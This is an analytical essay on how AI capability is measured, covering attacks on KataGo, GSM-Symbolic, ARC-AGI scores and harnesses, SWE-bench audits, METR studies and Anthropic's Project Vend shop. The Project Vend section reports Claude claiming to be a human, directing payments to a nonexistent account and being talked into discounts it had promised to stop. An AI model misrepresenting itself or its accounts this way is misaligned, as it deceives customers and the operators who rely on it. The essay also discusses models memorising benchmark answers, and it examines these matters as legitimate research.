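The best evidence for a gap comes from pairs of almost identical positions. Wang and colleagues broke a closed ring by changing one or two stones, without changing the best move, the state of any group or which player was ahead. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Two or three of the 256 channels (sets of values that each cover the whole board) in one layer of its network also changed strongly. When the researchers altered a position in which the ring was already broken, those channels showed nothing unusual. The mistake therefore seems to depend on the closed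 ring and not on the unfamiliar look of the board.

Wu's explanation for this is a specific bug, double counting. The network may count liberties by passing information from stone to stone, which works on ordinary groups, but fail to detect when it has gone all the way around a ring. If a ring has five liberties and the count goes round four times, the total would be 20, and the network would judge a group in danger to be safe.

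The results of the defences are harder to explain by a single gap in KataGo's play. To a person, the various rings are the same problem and the small group inside hardly matters, but KataGo learned to handle some rings and then lost to others. The gift attack doesn't involve rings, so there is at least one more gap. A comment on a forum copy of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the later experiments, suggests that the gift and "atari" attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. Go programs also have trouble with ladders, long diagonal chases that beginners learn early, and KataGo avoids this only because ordinary code marks the ladders for its network.

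KataGo probably judges groups by a method that works well on most shapes but is less general than a person's concept of a group. Breaking the ring changes its judgement so much that it is too strong to say it has no such concept, but the problem is more than a single gap.

A cleaner test would train KataGo on rings of certain sizes and shapes and then test it on others. If the training had repaired a concept, the improvement should carry over to all of them. The nine rounds of training were similar to this test, and the improvement carried over only partly.

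If KataGo had only a few gaps, each repair should make the next attack harder to find. The ring attack on the December 2023 network took 1,098 days of further training on a single graphics processor, while the attack on the May 2024 network took only 293. The researchers attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier attack, so a fair comparison would need several attackers trained in the same way against each version.

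The most direct test of the single-gap explanation would be to alter the two or three unusual channels while KataGo evaluates a position. If that corrected its evaluation of rings and left the rest of its play intact, the explanation would be much stronger. Wang and colleagues suggest targeting these channels but only measured their activity, and they warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

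## Language models on altered problems and unfamiliar puzzles

Researchers test language models by slightly altering a problem that a model can solve and checking whether the model still gets it right. This is similar to the earlier test in which researchers changed one or two stones on the board and checked whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them, but the problems and answers were on the web, so the models may have memorized some of them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested for this by changing the names and numbers in the problems.

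They turned 100 of the problems into templates. In one of the originals, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces Sophie and the nephew with blanks and the numbers with x, y, z and a total, so that

answer = total − x − y − z.

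One new version might feature Maria and her cousin, with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 15 rings and a total of 200, so the answer would be 120 balls. A model that applies the method should do equally well on both versions, while one that has memorized the answer 14 should fail on the new one.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of 100 problems, making 50 tests of 100 questions. Most models did a little worse on these tests than on the original problems. GPT-4o lost a fraction of a point, and a small model from the company Mistral lost about nine points. Each model's score also varied across the 50 tests, which the researchers took as a sign that its reasoning was fragile.

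Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model has probability p of solving each of n questions, its score has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Even if its ability never changed, it would score between about 72% and 88% on most of the tests. For most of the individual models, the average drop in score was also too small to rule out chance.

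Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers were often larger than the originals. In the toy template, the total runs from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so the template could never produce the original problem, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder for people too, so some of the drop probably came from a harder test, as with the second ImageNet.

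Neither objection explains the paper's best-known result. The researchers added a clause to each problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points for GPT-4o, 17.5 for o1-preview (then OpenAI's best reasoning model) and more than 65 for one small model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data instead of reasoning.

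Newer models do much better once someone checks the questions for ambiguity. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post that retested frontier models of 2026, found that some of the added clauses could reasonably change the calculation. Removing those "drastically reduced" the clauses' effect. For example, if five of Oliver's kiwis were rotten instead of small, some readers would leave them out and others would count them. A wrong answer would show only that the model read the question differently from the person who marked it. People also expect a school problem to contain only the facts they need, so trying to use every fact is sensible there, but it would be a bad habit in a doctor's office, where most of what a patient mentions may have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

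### Tower of Hanoi and river crossings

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025), by another group at Apple, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It tested them on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then

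T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same at every size.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, and sometimes better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Giving a model the algorithm in the prompt did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models collapse at larger sizes than ordinary models do but have the same basic limits.

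Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for failing. The comment also argues that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give. When Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, they could handle 15 disks.

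The limit on length doesn't fully explain why scores collapsed at about ten disks. Suppose a model needs ten tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) for each move and can produce 64,000. Eleven disks require 2,047 moves, so listing every move twice, once while reasoning and once in the answer, would take 2,047 × 20 = 40,940 tokens, which is well within the limit.

Occasional wrong moves are a better explanation for the failures on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. One wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that gets each move right with probability p solves a puzzle of m moves with probability pᵐ. If p is 0.99, the model solves five disks 73% of the time and seven disks 28% of the time, but ten disks only about once in 30,000 attempts. An all-or-nothing score can therefore make a model look brittle even though its reliability on each move never changes.

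But this does not explain the river crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With p at 0.99, it should have solved that crossing about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If that is right, the model's success on the Tower of Hanoi depended partly on how often people have written about it.

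### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The river crossings show why a test of reasoning needs problems that models have not already met in training. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this the basis of a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough data or enough handwritten rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, and leaving out the weights in his formula, it comes to

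generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what the system knows about the task before it starts learning. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply.

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If it takes another 400 bits to get from the shortest program that fits the training examples to one that solves the task, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. Suppose two systems then reach the same skill. One has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. The other has 0.1 of each, so it scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2 and is four times as intelligent by this measure. KataGo's 57 million training games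 would similarly lower its score.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to apply this idea. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then applies it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

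2 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 4 0 0   0 0 0 0    6 0 0 2
0 0 3 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0   0 4 0 0    6 7 0 0
0 0 0 0   2 0 3 0    0 0 0 5   0 1 0 5    0 0 0 3
```

The coloured cells seem to fall and pile up. The first example also fits a rule that sends every coloured cell to the bottom row, but the second rules this out, because the 4 stops on top of the 1. In the test grid, the two 6s stack in the first column, the 7 drops to the bottom of the second, and the 2 lands on the 3. The last two rows of the answer are therefore 6 0 0 2 and 6 7 0 3, and the rest is empty.

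Solving the puzzle takes little prior knowledge, mainly the ideas of an object and of falling. The solver has only two examples to learn from. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the last one should not help much with the next.

One objection to the definition is that nobody can apply it exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every task. ARC-AGI-1 therefore reports only the share of puzzles solved, and its design is meant to limit the role of priors and experience. This works poorly for language models because outsiders rarely know what they were trained on. Chollet also chose priors that people have from early childhood, so the test measures human-like intelligence, as he acknowledged. And someone who needs tax advice will care more about how well a system knows tax law than about how little material it needed to learn it.

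Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC puzzles. It has 75 million parameters (internal settings), which is small by current standards. Its developers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and made more training examples by altering existing ones. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. By Chollet's formula, the built-in layout counts as a prior and the altered puzzles count as experience, so the 76% is less impressive than the same score from a system without them.

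### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The best model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 when Chollet and colleagues published their paper on it in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal, and has to try the actions to work out what they do. ARC Prize tested the games on people with no special experience of puzzles, and people solved all of them.

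The scoring is strict. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each completed level earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level. This means that 100% is not an average person's score. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who completes every level with 1.44 times the standard number of actions would score exactly that.

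When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%, or about 0.5% after ARC Prize rescored the results. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

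High scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles but only 7.8% on the games. As late as November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. At least for these models, finding a rule from examples on a page is evidently a different skill from finding one by exploring a game.

### One model with two harnesses

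ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it information, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which shows the current state of the game and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. OpenAI examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, and found two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters.

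The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between actions, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record gets too long, the software summarises it (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting:

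| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. Even with reasoning switched off, in the bottom row, the score still rises by 61.5 points. There should be little private reasoning to keep in that case, so most of the gain probably comes from the better record of the game. In the Standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. It may have written more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

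The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it did not have to work out the game again at every move.

### Whether the extra points belong to the model

OpenAI argues that no test measures a model by itself, because someone has to choose the settings. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature, so it attributes the low scores to a harness that removed it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction.

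The technology news site TNW took the opposite view in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, arguing that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. TNW also criticised a comparison that it and many other outlets had printed between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

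ARC Prize decided to publish both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with this harness. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's tools. Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, if companies report the settings and the cost.

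Comparing two models with and without the memory features helps to separate the two influences:

| | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's headline goes too far. The memory features contain no information about any game, and they raised the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to 38.3%. Astra scored higher than that without them. The two scores come from different games, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the unpublished ones, so the comparison should, if anything, favour it. Astra must have been better at working out the games, and the features let it keep what it had worked out.

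The human testers could also remember what they had thought a minute earlier. The Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect, while the Standard harness is more like making a person play with no memory except a page of notes. A strong player might still manage with good notes, and there is some value in knowing which models can, but a low Standard score does not show that a model cannot learn a new game.

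The relevant score for customers is the one from the harness they will use. If an engineer connects Astra to a program that discards its reasoning, it may perform at the 62.7% level, regardless of the advertised score.

The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. The next table shows results since October. The Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site. The scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's own list, which doesn't name the harness, but for GPT-6.2 and Gemini they match the Provider Adapter scores in Faisal's article.

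| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points with the Standard harness. In the other column, GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead and the three are almost tied, because the best scores have reached the top of the scale. By November, the list was no longer much use for telling the leading models apart.

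### Harnesses built for particular games

A harness can also contain much of a person's own problem solving. Before the launch, ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a handwritten harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% therefore mostly measured the builders' understanding of that game. They had done part of the model's work, much as a doctor had done part of MYCIN's by writing the case summary.

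Other harnesses leave the game to the model but give it a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one that works roughly as follows:

1. The model looks at the grid and decides which parts are objects and what about them can change.
2. It writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model corrects it.
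4. The model plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

With two Claude models, this system scored about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the developers could study those games while they built the system. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a stronger model and kept the higher score. Even so, the same models scored far lower without the system, so they could evidently write and test such programs but did not do so reliably by themselves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. Strands makes the harness it tested, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

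Newer models seem to need less of this help. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat, and then wrote another program to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no such tools. In a competition for smaller systems, one entrant's program did best with all its extra components turned off, according to ARC Prize (2026). The same entrant found that results on the public games did not predict results on the private ones well.

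### New ability or training for the test

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to be difficult to prepare for. The games used for scoring are unpublished, and each has its own rules. Yet the best score with the Standard harness rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. The models may have become better at learning, or companies may have trained them on similar games.

The scoring formula can exaggerate a gain. A model that completes every level using three times as many actions as a human scores 11%. If it cuts that to 1.2 times, it scores 69% without completing any more levels. However, this probably explains only a small part of the rise. ARC Prize says that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so its score depends mostly on how many games it understands.

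The answers may also have leaked. Testing a model usually means sending the games to its company's computers, which is why ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private". DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data to be retained. There is no public evidence that any company trained on the unpublished games.

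A company can make its own games for training, so it does not need the exact ones. Models have clearly been trained on older ARC puzzles. In its review of the 2025 results, ARC Prize (2025) described a Google model that used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. Knowing the numbering is not enough to solve a puzzle, but the model's use of it suggests that it had seen many similar puzzles.

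The best evidence about ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with its performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from about 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On Witness it improved much less and statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

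Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though he cannot tell from his test what Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning. Both could be right, because practice on many puzzle games might teach a model to explore, form a guess and test it, which would help in any new game. It would also teach the model which rules puzzle designers tend to use, but that knowledge would help only in games that use those rules again. Opus 5's result on the unfamiliar combination suggests that it had learned a good deal about these rules, but one game is a small sample.

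There is less evidence about Astra. Its score without the memory features was about twice that of Opus 5, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games vary so much that it would be surprising if an entirely narrow skill produced these results. But Astra did not improve as dramatically elsewhere. TNW reports that it scored 61 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets.

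Researchers could investigate why Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by giving both models new games that share nothing with ARC-AGI-3 except the need to explore. Astra's lead should be about as large on these games if it came from a general ability, but most of it should disappear if it came from practice with grids and puzzle rules.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first scores will be better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar puzzles than later ones, because no company will have trained a model on the format. The first scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were 3% or lower, although some of the models tested had done well on the previous version.

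## AI agents given real work

Software can score an ARC-AGI game by counting levels and moves. Paid work is harder to score because a client or colleague has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. An *agent*, an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, can pass every automatic check and still produce work that isn't good enough. Programming is a good place to look for this gap because programmers test their code automatically and also review each other's changes before accepting them.

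### The SWE-bench Verified audit

From August 2024, AI companies commonly reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an *issue* (a report of a bug or a missing feature) that people had already fixed. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else.

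OpenAI created this set by having engineers screen an earlier one for faulty problems. In February 2026 it stopped using it, for reasons given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

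- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One issue asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

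OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it checked, but that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark because it picked problems that a model often failed. The flawed problems it found number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole set. By OpenAI's count, an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

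The projects are public, and some models had also been trained on the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, but it could account for much of a gain that size.

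OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A narrow test makes an agent look worse than it is, but tests can also make it look better, because they ignore much of what matters to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a program. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR did not tell the maintainers who had written them.

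The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only about 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI code reflect differences of taste or changing standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept its work on 30%, the adjusted rate is

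30/0.68 ≈ 44%,

and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 16. Across the five models, the average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not really fix the issue. METR made the review more lenient in one respect by telling the maintainers not to mind if a change came without new tests. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can normally revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may do better.

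METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, suggests how much work remains on a rejected change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none ready to use. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, on average. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per issue, so the agent had apparently done a good part of the job.

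That estimate leaves out the time a programmer spends explaining the task, waiting for the agent and reading what it wrote. It is also based on four changes. Timing people as they work with and without an agent is a better way to find out whether it saves time.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

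The result is expressed as

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The table also includes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025.

| | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
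| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. They could predict fairly well which tasks would be long, so their mistake was specific to AI rather than a general problem with judging time.

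Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them more on tasks they knew better. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

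These are unusual working conditions. Someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code could have saved time with the same tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding otherwise. The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is also uncertain. But it is good evidence that people can misjudge both whether AI helps them and how much.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good description of coding with AI. METR (2026) reports that both groups in the second trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, were faster with AI on average, although both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with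 AI but twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time for three of them by 80% and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 2.4 hours in total, or 24%. If the developer leaves those three out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI for the study. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but cannot say by how much.

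### Claude runs a shop

The developers could step in whenever the AI went wrong. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave its model Claude more independence by having it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work.

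*Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes the first month. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. When customers began asking for tungsten cubes as a joke, it bought them and sold them at a loss. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into discounts, and after one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it said it would end the discounts but resumed them within days. For a day or so, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

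Avoiding many of these mistakes required no deep knowledge of business. A human shopkeeper would check the cost before quoting a price, or learn to do so after the first loss. Claude's training to be helpful probably made matters worse, because an assistant is usually right to agree to a reasonable-sounding request, but a shop that keeps doing so will go out of business.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company made several changes:

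- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, took over the shop.
- The stock list now showed what each item had cost.
- Claude got a web browser for comparing prices, a system for keeping track of customers and orders, and a way to collect payment before it ordered anything.
- Before quoting a price or a delivery date, it had to follow a procedure and look up both.
- A second copy of Claude acted as chief executive and set targets.

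The shop expanded to other cities, and money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped a great deal. The chief executive seems to have helped much less. It reduced the number of discounts, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It was the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and, like Ariane 5's standby unit, shared the weaknesses of the system it was supposed to back up.

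Because the model and the tools changed together, the results do not show which mattered more. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones would have helped separate their effects. The procedures are a form of enveloping, since Claude no longer had to remember to check costs, but they covered only the situations Anthropic had thought of. In the second phase, Claude was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months in advance, until someone told it that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

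### The Remote Labor Index

The shop was a single case, and its owners were also its customers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of paid work. Its 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers who find work online, include animations, building plans, product designs, sound editing and data analysis. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth about $144,000. The agent gets the client's brief and files. For each project, three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

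In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Those six projects were cheaper than average and made up 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, and found corrupted files in 17.6%. For example, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and charts for the web. They often could not check their own work when that meant looking at a drawing or playing a game.

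Scores have risen quickly since then. The table uses figures from Mazeika and colleagues and from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the update that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Projects completed acceptably | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
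| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's first published score, which was slightly higher at 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted that evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well above the other agents.

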